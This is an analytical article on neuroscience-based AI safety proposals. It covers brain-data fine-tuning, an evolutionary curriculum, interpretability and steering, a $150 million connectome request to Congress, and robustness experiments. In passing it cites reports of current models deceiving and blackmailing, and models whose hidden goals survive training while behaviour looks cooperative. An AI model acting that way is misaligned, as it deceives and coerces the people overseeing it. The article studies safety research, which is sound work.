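| Speech, average across languages | 39 |
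| Human behaviour, the benchmark they use | 10 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 8.7 to 13.3 |
| Functional MRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 |

Implanted electrodes reach the benchmark and functional MRI comes close. But speaking is also behaviour, and no method in the roadmap's survey of human recordings comes near the information rate of speech. The comparison may also overstate the value of brain recordings, because when a machine decodes text from someone's brain, much of the information may be about words the experimenter already knows. A company training an AI wants to know what the person thought of those words. The better reason to collect brain data is therefore to get information that people can't or won't put into words.

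Mineault and colleagues also consider inferring what the brain optimises and giving AI suitable versions of those goals. An AI whose drive to make paper clips could be satisfied, as thirst can, would gain less and less from each additional one. Researchers could estimate the brain's goals from behaviour and dopamine signals, or train networks on different goals and see which network comes closest to a brain. A serious problem with the second method is that very different goals can fit equally well. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts.

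### A mind with inspectable parts

Six of the co-authors, including Eli Bingham and Zenna Tavares, proposed developing better cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents what it knows, updates it, reasons and acts. Programmers usually build one from separate modules with clear interfaces, so they can check each module on its own. Experts have so far built most of them by hand, over many years, for narrow tasks.

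Nobody has managed to write down formally everything that people take for granted. Children, for example, seem to assume that a toy still exists when it is under a blanket. Such assumptions help people explore safely and learn from few examples. Bingham and colleagues propose collecting tasks that people do much better than machines, recording what people do, and training a model to do the same. If this worked, the model would pick up the assumptions without anyone having to list them.

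One of their examples is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. When they wrote, language models still did worse than people on ARC, and they took such a gap as a good sign that human assumptions would help. More recent models have closed the gap on the original version. The benchmark may still reveal something about people, but the gap turned out to be a poor guide to what AI developers needed.

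Bingham and colleagues would train three models on the human data. The task might be to look at a wobbly tower of blocks and say which way it will fall.

1. A model of behaviour predicts the answers, for instance that seven people in ten will say "left".
2. A model of cognition writes a short program that would produce such answers. It might estimate where each block is, with some error, simulate gravity and report the result.
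3. A model of inference works out how a mind with limited time would run the program. A person might imagine three falls, whereas a computer could calculate thousands.

The third model relies on a theory called resource rationality, which holds that people make the best use they can of limited time and memory. In simple terms, they choose the way of thinking that maximises

expected value of the answer − cost of the thinking

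The model of behaviour would be easier to build than the other two, and there is some evidence that it is feasible. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model on data from 160 psychology tasks and used it to predict what people would do.

The proposal covers all three of DeepMind's headings. The tasks and human data would specify the assumptions, the ability to recombine knowledge should make the system robust, and readable programs would help with assurance. If a household robot broke a vase, an inspector could search its programs for a faulty belief, such as that the vase was fixed to the shelf. But Bingham and colleagues also want these programs to be able to use large language models as components. If the faulty belief came from one of those models, the inspector would have to examine billions of unlabelled numbers.

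### Raising an AI like an animal

Zador wrote the proposal for an evolutionary curriculum, in which engineers would build AI abilities in the order that evolution produced them in animals. He compares these engineers to alien archaeologists trying to reproduce a car. The archaeologists could copy what it does and end up with a sledge, or copy its parts without knowing what they are for and make the tyres out of steel. He would have them follow the history of car design instead, because the early models were simple enough to understand.

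Zador's safety argument is about what he calls alien errors, mistakes that no person or animal would make. An image classifier labels a cow on sand a camel because camels usually appear on sand. A Tesla whose owner had summoned it drove into a private jet. Developers can fix each error, but others keep turning up. Animals had to recognize predators and prey against all sorts of backgrounds long before humans began labeling photographs, so Zador expects machines with a similar history to pay less attention to the background. These machines would still make mistakes, but people could anticipate them. He thinks alien errors matter even if a machine is safer on average, because nobody would accept a car that occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child.

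The programme would work like this:

1. Engineers train simulated animals to move towards some things and away from others.
2. They compress what the animals have learned into an artificial genome, a description much smaller than the network itself.
3. They use the genome to generate the next generation's networks, which start with those abilities and train on something harder.
4. They repeat this as the tasks progress to combining several senses, dealing with predators and rivals, cooperating, and using tools.

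Researchers already have two methods for compressing a network's weights into a genome. In one, a small network generates the weights of a larger one. The other stores only the probabilities of different weights, so the same genome produces a varied population. This second method works better than the first when the compression is severe. Zador's simulated animals would learn by ordinary training rather than by an imitation of natural selection. They would also pass on what they learned, which real animals can't do through their genes.

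He uses a simple calculation to show why the order might matter. Suppose finding a good solution takes 20 choices between left and right, with no feedback until the end. A blind search may have to try 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. If the searcher can recognise four waypoints, the search splits into five stages of four choices each. Each stage has 2⁴, or 16, paths, so the whole search takes at most 5 × 16 = 80 tries.

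The calculation explains why a curriculum can help, but it greatly exaggerates the benefit for AI, as Zador partly concedes when he calls it a vast simplification. Ordinary training uses calculus to find a direction at every step instead of searching blindly. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the waypoints and that they lie on the way to a safe machine, though evolution's waypoints led to crocodiles as well as humans.

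Zador also hopes the curriculum will produce machines that can balance several goals. Suppose an engineer tries to build in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. The usual method is to add the goals together:

L = β₁ · Law₁ + β₂ · Law₂ + β₃ · Law₃

Here each β sets how much weight a law gets. In practice, Zador says, one law tends to dominate. A thirsty zebra at a watering hole full of crocodiles balances its goals better, because its ancestors had to weigh drinking against being eaten. However, natural selection favored zebras by a single measure, the number of descendants they left. Whoever runs a simulated savannah has to define success there, and so still has to decide how much weight to give drinking.

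The most ambitious part of the proposal is what Zador calls "AI domestication". Dogs learned to read human signals because they already shared much of our social and emotional circuitry. He expects machines that pass through similar stages to have enough in common with people to cooperate with them too. But wolves also share that circuitry, and they don't make safe pets. Dogs differ because people bred them over many generations to get along with humans. Zador's curriculum includes cooperation, but he doesn't explain how it would select for cooperation with people. So far he has a detailed plan with tests, but no results from the full programme.

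### Neuroscience on artificial networks

The proposal to use neuroscientists' methods for interpretability has the best record, because AI researchers were already using them. It addresses assurance, since an auditor who can examine a model's internals might catch a problem that nobody thought to test for, or tell whether a false answer came from ignorance, repetition of a falsehood, or deceit.

One study of an image classifier followed a pattern familiar from decades of work on the visual cortex. The researchers looked for images that strongly activated particular units, and suspected that some of the units detected curves. They showed these units curves at different angles and plotted the responses to produce what neuroscientists call tuning curves. Then they wrote the weights for a similar circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main findings. This last step is the strongest evidence that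 they understood the mechanism, and it would be hard to do in a monkey.

Most units in a language model are harder to label, because they respond to several unrelated things. Estimates of the share with a single clear meaning range from none to 35 per cent. Neuroscientists had met the same problem and had moved from studying single cells to studying patterns across many. AI researchers made a similar move with the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a model's activity h as a sum of features:

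h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is that pattern's current strength. Training keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few features are active at once. People find these features easier to interpret than single units. The idea is close to sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used for years.

Researchers can also add a feature to see what it does, by replacing h with h + αd for some strength α. In Golden Gate Claude, a version of the language model Claude, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring almost every conversation back to the bridge. The same method could suppress flattery or dangerous instructions. Mineault and colleagues think such methods might make models safer, and steering doesn't have to make a model more capable.

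It is less clear how much neuroscientists still have to offer here. They designed many of their tools for noisy recordings of a few cells, while an AI researcher can read every number in the network exactly. Some of their most powerful methods are for systems with feedback loops, which transformers mostly lack. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas, and that neuroscientists may now gain more by borrowing from them.

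### What they want funded

Mineault and colleagues recommend five projects for a coordinated effort within seven years, perhaps by a national laboratory or a start-up:

- better devices for recording brain activity in animals and people;
- large collections of recordings made during natural behaviour;
- virtual animals that might pass the embodied Turing test, in an environment that could later host the evolutionary curriculum;
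- reconstructions of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons;
- large AI models of brain activity that cover many species.

Mineault and colleagues would leave three other areas to ordinary academic research: making AI more robust with brain data, developing better interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for human-like representations. The five coordinated projects would mostly produce data and tools for neuroscience, while the work that researchers could try soonest on AI systems would get no special organisation. A practical reason is that a university group can test an interpretability tool but can't easily develop a new brain implant. But a funder who paid for all five projects could greatly improve neuroscience without making AI any safer. Mineault and colleagues consider that a good fallback, because the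 tools would also help people with brain diseases.

### What changed since the manifesto

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge the shift, writing that much of NeuroAI "has historically been focused on increasing capabilities" and that it could also improve safety "without dramatically increasing capabilities". In The Transmitter, Mineault says that "brains can be more than just a source of inspiration for AI capabilities". In both places they present safety as an additional aim, without saying that the earlier one was wrong.

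| Aim in the manifesto | Safety label in the roadmap | What changed in the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Robustness | Networks trained to match neural recordings; tests against deliberate attacks |
| Virtual animals that pass the embodied Turing test | Simulation | Models that must also predict brain activity; otherwise much the same |
| Building abilities in evolutionary order | "AI domestication" | An artificial genome between generations; otherwise much the same |
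| Brain maps and recordings as guides to design | Simulation | The goal extends to copying a human brain |
| Lower energy use | None | No proposal has this as its aim |
| None | Specification | Fine-tuning on brain data; inferring the brain's goals |
| None | Assurance | Neuroscientists' methods for inspecting networks |

Robustness is the clearest case of an old aim with a new label. Zador and colleagues wanted to fix brittle game-playing programs to make AI more useful, and Mineault and colleagues describe the same kind of failure as a security risk. The new label is fair because brittleness makes AI both less useful and less secure, but an experiment on flexible behaviour would be the same under either label.

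The plan for virtual animals changed even less. Zador and colleagues expected to adapt them to robots that would "solve real-world problems", and Mineault and colleagues want them partly as a step towards safe agents, but both goals require the same simulated muscles, senses and physics.

The proposals for specification and assurance are not in the manifesto, but some of them are older ideas. In 2016, Sarma and Hay proposed grounding an AI's values in mammalian emotions, and in 2017, Hassabis and colleagues suggested studying artificial networks with neuroscientists' methods. The proposal to fine-tune on brain data to capture human judgement owes the most to the concern with safety, because it starts from the question of what people want.

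Marblestone, Tolias and Zador signed both documents, but Zador joined the roadmap late. When Mineault and colleagues summarised it online in December 2024, they listed 14 authors and seven proposals, without Zador or the evolutionary curriculum. The April 2025 revision adds the curriculum as an eighth proposal and credits it to Zador, though the abstract still doesn't mention evolution.

His proposal is also the closest to the manifesto. To support their focus on artificial animals, Zador and colleagues quoted the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's remark that abstract thought is "a new trick" resting on much older skills. In the roadmap, Zador cites Moravec again to make the same argument and promises AI that is both safe and capable. The roadmap as a whole moved from capabilities towards safety, but its main later addition brought back much of the original case for capabilities.

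## A narrower safety case: map the brain's reward circuits

In August 2025, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, two of the roadmap's co-authors, turned one of its ideas into a request to Congress. They proposed mapping five mammalian brains in full, largely because engineers might learn what to reward in an AI from the circuits that reward a mammal for bonding or playing.

### From chatbots to mouse brains

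The argument has four steps:

1. Companies shape their most advanced models with reward signals, and these can push a model into bad behaviour, as they can an animal.
2. Mammals learn from reward too. Structures deep below the cortex produce several reward signals, which encourage bonding, parenting and play. Marblestone and Payne think this layered system keeps most mammals' impulses in check, and that AI has nothing like it.
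3. Nobody has a full wiring diagram of these circuits for any mammal. The best maps cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex and miss the deep structures altogether.
4. Someone should therefore map whole brains, with the cells and synapses labelled, so that AI researchers can study how the circuits work.

Marblestone and Payne think current training methods are inadequate because they change a model's outward behaviour but may leave its hidden goals unchanged. They compare such a model to a sociopath who acts cooperatively but cares about nobody. The example is awkward for them because a sociopath also has a mammal's brain. The second step is the weakest for the same reason. People mostly cooperate partly because of their reward circuits, but also because of their upbringing and the police. In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues partly credited societies with discouraging harmful behaviour,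 and a brain map would not include that social influence.

### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Payne call the project the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. It would cost $150 million over five years, with about $50 million going to equipment such as microscopes and $100 million to running costs. That averages $30 million a brain, which is roughly what they expect a mouse connectome to cost in the near future.

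A mouse connectome would cost billions with older methods, mainly because people have to correct the software's tracing of each neuron. Marblestone and Payne estimate that this work would take hundreds of person-years, but the roadmap they co-wrote cites an estimate of 300,000 to a million. The larger estimate is more plausible, because checking the fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years and Payne says a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger. At that ratio, checking a mouse brain would take more than 200,000 person-years.

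Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, is trying to remove most of this work. Its method, released in October 2025, makes each neuron produce a random mixture of protein tags. If the software loses track of a thin fibre and finds two candidates on the far side of the gap, it can choose the one with matching tags. With 18 tags, each present or absent, and all mixtures equally likely, a wrong candidate would match by chance only about once in 262,000 (2¹⁸) cases. The researchers also swell the tissue so that a light microscope can show details that once required an electron microscope.

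The timetable is brisk:

- **Year 1:** install the microscopes and publish a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres.
- **Year 2:** finish a male mouse, about 500 cubic millimetres, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled.
- **Year 3:** label the reward circuits and launch an online viewer for AI laboratories.
- **Year 4:** add the prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, the territorial tree shrew and the highly cooperative naked mole-rat, and hold a hackathon where alignment researchers look for useful circuits.
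- **Year 5:** finish the data, open the facility to outside users and plan medical and computing spin-offs with other federal agencies.

The fifth brain is a female mouse's, which has no date in the timetable.

Marblestone and Payne want the National Science Foundation (NSF) to use its power to make agreements outside the normal grant system, and to spend the extra $30 million a year on a "focused research organization", a non-profit with full-time staff, a single goal and a closing date. They argue that no company could earn enough from a map that everyone can use for free, and that university groups can't assign dozens of engineers to one project for five years. They also point out that Congress's multi-year funding for the national BRAIN Initiative went to the National Institutes of Health, not the NSF. These are good reasons for the public to pay for a brain map, but they don't depend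 on concerns about AI.

In December 2025, Marblestone told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that it was still undecided who would pay. A wider programme, including the human steering circuits, would need hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome. The project's $19 million budget is less than Marblestone and Payne want for one year.

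### The sweet lesson

In his Asterisk essay "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", Marblestone argues at length that reward circuits should be more useful to AI than other parts of the brain, which the request to Congress doesn't explain. The title refers to Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Marblestone describes AI as a combination of architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but have hardly explored training signals. They tend to choose something mathematically simple, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have built many specialised signals and switched them on at different stages of life.

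A reward for having offspring would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals need circuits that reward them along the way, for warmth, food, play and exploration. Marblestone suggests that this is why young squirrels are drawn to acorns and beavers to sticks, even though the learning parts of their brains are built in much the same way.

His claim that engineers have mastered learning rules is too strong. In the same essay he says that no current AI can learn continuously, as animals do, which sounds like a gap in the learning rules. But his claim about training signals could still be right.

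Marblestone says openly that much of his theory comes from Steven Byrnes and his division of the brain into learning and steering parts. Inborn circuits don't contain learned concepts such as a friend, so Byrnes proposes that the brain has "Thought Assessors", which learn to predict what the inborn circuits are about to do. Marblestone explained them to Patel with a spider:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a child, and an inborn circuit makes her flinch.
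2. A Thought Assessor tries to predict the flinch from the activity of neurons in the learning part of her brain.
3. Neurons that represent spiders help with the prediction, so their connections to the Thought Assessor get stronger.
4. Later, hearing the word "spider" is enough to activate the Thought Assessor, and the inborn circuits can use its prediction to produce a reward or a penalty.

A very simple Thought Assessor could work like this:

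p = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, with each weight changing by η(f − p)xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activity of neuron j, wⱼ is the strength of its connection, and p is the predicted flinch. The value of f is 1 if the child flinches and 0 if she doesn't, and η sets the speed of learning. The inborn circuit doesn't need a concept of a spider. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including some for laughter, tears and goosebumps.

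The evidence is encouraging but indirect. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. But those regions also regulate breathing and body temperature, so the extra cell types may have little to do with teaching. Songbirds provide better evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and when it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The bird's brain therefore computes a reward from something it has learned, and adjusts that reward depending on whether the bird is practising or courting. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from proven.

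### What a wiring diagram would show

Researchers discovered the songbird's reward signal by recording from neurons, and other groups have identified circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus, all without a map of the whole brain. Marblestone replies that separate experiments are very slow. Neuroscientists still don't know how many kinds of dopamine signal a mammal has, or whether the prefrontal cortex is wired to hearing in the same way as it is to vision. A connectome could answer many such questions at once. The fly connectome shows about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

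Comparing maps can also help. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that about 95 per cent of the cells in the brain are common to male and female flies. The rest may explain why males court and females lay eggs, so biologists have far fewer cells to investigate.

A wiring diagram can leave out the most important part of a reward. Suppose a mouse meets a stranger, and its reward for approaching is

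r = a × contact − b × threat

A map with labelled neurotransmitters could show that the contact and threat signals reach the same dopamine neuron, and that contact excites it while threat inhibits it. It would not reliably give the strengths of those connections, a and b. If the reward is a × contact − b × threat and both signals are 1, a mouse with a = 3 and b = 1 gets a reward of 2 and approaches another mouse. A mouse with the same wiring but a = 1 and b = 3 gets −2 and runs away. Researchers can estimate a connection's strength only roughly from the size of the synapse. The strengths also depend on the animal's state, since a mouse that has been alone for a while is keener on company.

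Mineault and colleagues list other things that a standard connectome lacks, such as learning rules and the effects of chemicals that act on whole circuits. In the worm, neurons also signal to each other outside their synapses, so activity spreads differently from what the wiring predicts. Nobody knows how much this matters in larger animals.

When Patel asked why a connectome would reveal the brain's learning algorithm, Marblestone conceded that it more or less wouldn't for someone who starts with no theory. He sees it as a very large number of constraints on theories that researchers already have. Byrnes's theory is specific enough for a map to test. It predicts many separate steering signals, each with its own predictor, mostly in and around a region called the striatum. A map that instead showed one general reward signal going everywhere would be strong evidence against the theory. Having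 a theory to test partly answers Gershman's objection that data are useless without one.

Marblestone also told Patel that researchers could record brain activity and train a model to predict it from the wiring. That would help with the missing strengths, but the initiative's milestones don't include any recordings from living animals.

The choice of animals is also a problem. With one brain from each species, nobody can tell whether a difference between the vole and the mouse is due to pair bonding, some other feature of voles, or that particular vole. Comparing one male mouse with one female has the same problem. Payne himself wrote in 2024 that understanding how brains vary would take "many comparisons between connectomes".

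### From a vole to a training method

Marblestone and Payne call the finished maps a "template" and a "reference design" for AI, but they don't describe a training method that uses them. They would give AI laboratories the online viewer, invite alignment researchers to the hackathon, and hope that someone finds a circuit worth borrowing. To get from a prairie vole to a safer AI agent, researchers would still have to:

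1. find the circuits that keep the vole with its partner;
2. record and disturb those circuits in living voles to learn what they compute;
3. write the computation as a reward function;
4. decide what should count as a partner for an AI agent;
5. train the agent and check that it behaves well in situations it hasn't met before.

The initiative would fund much of the first step but none of the others. The fourth may be the hardest, because a vole's attachment to one partner is different from goodwill towards everyone.

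In Asterisk, Marblestone wants engineers to copy how the brain teaches itself, without copying the brain exactly. He proposes comparing related species with different social instincts to find out which inborn signals an animal needs before it can develop something like friendliness. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who has become more hopeful about alignment because a baby can strongly influence its mother, who is far more intelligent and powerful. If researchers knew how the maternal instinct gives the baby this influence, they might be able to design a similar reward for AI. They can study the question, but nobody has an answer that an engineer could program.

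Marblestone is also much more cautious in Asterisk than in the request to Congress. In the request, he and Payne write that the United States "must possess a biological blueprint for safe reward design", and they cite deception and blackmail by current models as a reason to act. In Asterisk, he warns against overselling the approach and says it might not work on a superintelligence. He adds that if large language models can reach general intelligence without becoming more like brains, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. The request should have included this caveat, because the models it cites are large language models.

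### The two safety proposals compared

| | 2024 roadmap | Connectome proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Neuroscientists and AI safety funders | Congress |
| Breadth | Eight lines of research | One set of brain maps |
| Safety problem | Robustness, specification and assurance | Specification: what to reward |
| What would count as failure | Depends on the line of research | Missing the mapping milestones; no test of AI safety |

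As the audience changed, the reasons given for the map changed more than the plan itself. In his 2024 announcement, Payne had put continual learning and lower energy use ahead of safety, but in the pitch to Congress, safety came first. IFP also changed how it described the collection. An early PDF of the proposal presents it as ideas "to accelerate AI for science and security", while the web version presents it as ideas to prepare the world for advanced AI. Both versions have the same animals, budget and timetable.

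Congress also heard about fewer options. Mineault and colleagues treat connectomics as one of several ways to discover what the brain rewards. Another is to work backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons report the prediction error δ, the earlier formula for temporal-difference learning can be rearranged:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

A researcher who recorded the prediction error δ and could estimate the animal's predictions V could calculate the reward without a complete wiring diagram. Mineault and colleagues warn that real dopamine signals are too varied for this to be simple, and estimating V is also hard. Still, a legislator deciding whether to spend $150 million might want to know about this method.

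Marblestone and Payne addressed only the specification problem. They also promised help with "AI robustness" in the PDF's subtitle, but said almost nothing about adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs. The narrower focus is an improvement in one respect, because it makes clear that the safety case depends on the belief that mammals' reward circuits contain something engineers can reuse.

It is harder to say what would prove that belief wrong. Mineault and colleagues sometimes report that a method is making little progress. One of their methods for finding the brain's goals relies on scores for how closely networks resemble the brain, and those scores had barely improved in six years on nine sets of visual data. The connectome proposal sets clear deadlines for its maps, so it would be obvious if the map of the male mouse brain was late. But the initiative could map all five brains on time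 and meet every milestone without any AI laboratory learning anything from the maps.

Researchers could try the missing steps now on the fruit fly. They have its complete wiring diagram and know a good deal about its dopamine neurons. They could try to derive a reward function from these, train a simple agent with it, and compare that agent with one whose reward an engineer wrote by hand. A fly's drives wouldn't make an AI kind, but the attempt would show, before Congress pays to map a mouse brain, whether researchers can turn a wiring diagram into a training signal.

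## Does learning from the brain make AI safer or only more capable?

If researchers did turn a fly's wiring into a working training signal, the agent they trained might get better at finding food without becoming any safer. Engineers could use much of what neuroscientists learn to make AI either safer or more capable, and the scientists who publish a finding can't control how it is used. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly raising capability. Supporters and critics of the roadmap disagree most about whether research on the brain can do that.

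### Understanding comes before copying

Bostrom's arguments for the safety of a copied human brain apply to a finished copy. A research team would spend years learning how parts of the brain work before it could copy a whole one, and in the meantime someone could use that knowledge to build a different kind of AI.

People who worry about AI risk have long considered whole brain emulation (a working copy of a particular brain in a computer) desirable but unrealistic. Byrnes explains why in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build a brain-like AGI from scratch, and that somebody would probably do so first. That AGI could learn as people do without caring about people.

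Byrnes calls it hopeless to try to emulate a brain by copying every detail without understanding any of them. Even a full connectome leaves out gene expression and the glial cells that surround neurons, among other things. Nobody can measure and simulate all of it, so researchers have to understand the brain well enough to decide which details matter. He thinks the best case would be to have complete maps of human brains on a hard drive before anyone works out the brain's algorithms. Emulation might then arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI. It could still take several years longer, because an emulation has to preserve one person's memories in a new format, while a new AGI can start with none.

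Mineault and colleagues see a related risk that coarse simulations might speed up work on the next generation, so society could get less warning than Bostrom expected. They reply that a copied brain only has to be safer than the alternatives. That is a fair standard for the finished copy, but it doesn't cover a brain-like machine that might be built first.

### Which part of the brain to study first

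Byrnes proposes changing the order of the research. He relies on differential progress, which means advancing safety-relevant knowledge faster than knowledge that mainly makes AI more capable.

Suppose engineers would have a brain-like learning algorithm in 20 years, and neuroscientists would understand the human social drives in 25. For the five years in between, people could build a powerful learner that nobody knew how to make kind. A project that sped up the work on social drives by ten years and the work on the algorithm by two would reverse the order, so that neuroscientists would understand the drives in 15 years and engineers would have the algorithm in 18. A project that sped up both by ten years would leave the five-year gap and give everyone ten fewer years to prepare.

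Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places the innate drives, well before they understand the cortex. He says that neuroscientists are doing the opposite, and that almost all the best ones with a talent for algorithms study the parts of the brain that learn. They want to know how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward.

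He also thinks the cortex is the easier part to understand, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) offers some support. The paper proposes that the cortex has fewer types of neuron than the hypothalamus and brainstem because the cortex and other learning regions grow by repeating similar modules, much as AI companies add parameters to a network. If so, a team that understood one module might build a more capable machine just by adding more of them, while each drive could need its own study. Byrnes's order would then be more important but also harder to keep.

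He favours brain mapping because he expects it to help mostly with understanding the drives. A map of the cortex would mainly show what one animal has learned, and it would be hard to work out from that how the cortex learns, just as it would be hard to work out from a chatbot's weights how the company trained it. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of peculiar circuits that few researchers have traced, and a map would show how they connect.

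This argument for the connectome proposal is better than most of those in Marblestone and Payne's essay, but knowledge of the brain's drives, too, could be used to make AI more capable. For example, an engineer could copy the brain's reward for exploration to make an agent learn faster, and leave out its reward for bonding.

### Sorting the proposals

The roadmap's summary table gives each of its eight proposals a safety heading, such as robustness or assurance, but has no column for capability. One way to fill the gap is to ask what each proposal would mainly produce if it worked.

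| Proposal | Main product | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Both | Vision that resists attack is safer; vision that copes with unfamiliar scenes is also more useful |
| Embodied digital twins | More capable AI | They produce a controller that can move a body and explore; how safely depends on the animal it imitates |
| Biophysically detailed models | Both | A complete copy of a person would have human values and human abilities; partial knowledge might supply only the abilities |
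| Better cognitive architectures | Both | Inspectors could read the programs, but the training tasks are ones that people still do better than machines |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Both | The aim is human judgement; the gains so far are in speech recognition and learning from few examples |
| Evolutionary curriculum | More capable AI | It builds perception, movement and tool use, and doesn't explain how to select for cooperation with people |
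| Inferring the brain's goals | Both, but mostly safer AI | It concerns what an AI pursues, though a well-chosen reward also speeds up learning |
| Neuroscientists' methods for interpretability | Safer AI | Inspecting a finished model doesn't give it new abilities |

Only interpretability clearly satisfies the stated preference, and a company could still use interpretability findings to build a better model. Mineault and colleagues, discussing embodied twins, ask whether imitating brains and behaviour could be "an alternative path toward highly capable AI". A funder following this preference would want some reason to think a proposal would improve safety more than capabilities, but nobody has measured either effect for most of the proposals.

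Researchers also use the same methods to study capability directly. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training one language model to match people's brain recordings less closely and another to match them more closely, to test whether the match affects how well a model handles language.

The roadmap has a stronger defence than its stated preference. If Gershman is right that engineers no longer need the brain to make AI more capable, publishing more about the brain does little harm. But anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the brain should still be useful for safety when it has stopped being useful for capability. Plausibly, companies have searched much harder for ways to make models powerful than for ways to make them safe, so more safety methods may be left to find. This explanation fits interpretability well but fits the evolutionary curriculum badly,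 because Zador supports that proposal with much the same argument he once made for capability.

### Testing robustness with a substitute brain

Researchers have tested robustness more than any other part of the safety case. Four earlier studies in the roadmap used recordings or properties of animals' visual neurons to improve image classifiers, and reported accuracy gains of 9 to 37 per cent over ordinary networks on pictures that were noisy or had been altered to fool the classifier. Ordinary networks are too weak a baseline, though, because engineers already have a good defence that doesn't involve brains.

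That defence is adversarial training. During training, a program attacks each picture, and the network learns to label the attacked version correctly. It looks for weights w that make this number small:

average over all pictures of max L(w, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the picture, which can alter each pixel by at most ε. The inner "max" means that the attacker picks the δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. Training against these attacks works, but Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks for datasets of tiny pictures took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

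It also isn't obvious why brain data should help at all. The recordings show how neurons respond to ordinary pictures, and a defence has to work on altered ones. To find out whether robustness can pass from one system to another in this way, Mineault and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network that they knew to be robust:

1. They made a "teacher" robust by adversarial training. It was a small network that classified digits from MNIST-1D, a made-up data set in which each digit is a list of 40 numbers.
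2. They trained "students" with the same architecture. Some learned only the teacher's labels. Others also had to match its internal activity on unaltered examples, so that pairs of digits that looked similar to the teacher looked similar to the student.
3. They varied the number of different training examples from 5,000 to 640,000 but kept the amount of training the same.
4. They attacked the students and compared their accuracy.

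Matching the teacher's activity helped at every data size. With the fewest examples and a fairly strong attack (ε = 0.16), students that learned only from labels scored 45 per cent, those that also matched the teacher scored 62 per cent, and those given adversarial training scored 68 per cent. Matching closed about three-quarters of the gap between label-only and adversarial training, although the matched students had never trained on an attacked example. It also raised accuracy on unaltered digits, so this safety experiment made the networks somewhat more capable too.

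Adding the matching step to adversarial training improved it by at most about 1 per cent. Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining 1 per cent would otherwise take about twice the computing power, but a company might still find it easier to buy that computing power than to record from brains.

They then used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and a larger teacher that other researchers had already made robust. This time, to imitate the noise in brain recordings, they added random noise of 5 or 10 per cent of the activity's size to the teacher's activity before the student tried to match it. Without noise, matching again made the student more robust, but the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the noise increased.

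Noise limits the usefulness of raw brain recordings. If the noise in a single recording is as large as the signal, reducing it to 5 per cent of the signal takes 400 repeats, because averaging over n repeats divides the noise by √n. For 5,000 pictures shown for one second each, this would take more than 550 hours, while a session with the electrodes the roadmap considers lasts three or four. Mineault and colleagues suggest using a digital twin, which learns from many pictures and neurons at once and can therefore predict an animal's response without most of the noise.

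The simulations are also close to a best case. The students had the same architecture as the teacher and could match the activity of its complete layers, and the teacher was robust by design. Brain cells may not be such good teachers. Mineault and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Guo and colleagues, which argued that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as the corresponding neurons. If so, people's resistance to adversarial attacks must come partly from something that recordings of those neurons don't capture. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from brain data to robust networks is "rather narrow", and are more hopeful about understanding the principles behind human robustness.

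### Experiments with real brain data

The best evidence that real brain data can help comes from *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024). They trained neural networks both to classify images and to match activity in one of seven areas of the human visual system. For the brain activity, they used responses predicted by models trained on brain scans, much as Mineault and colleagues later recommended.

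The classifiers became harder to fool, and matching later visual areas, where the brain represents whole objects, generally helped more than matching early ones. Classifiers that matched random signals gained nothing, and neither did classifiers that matched real brain responses to the wrong pictures. These good controls show that the benefit came from information about the pictures, not from giving the network an extra task.

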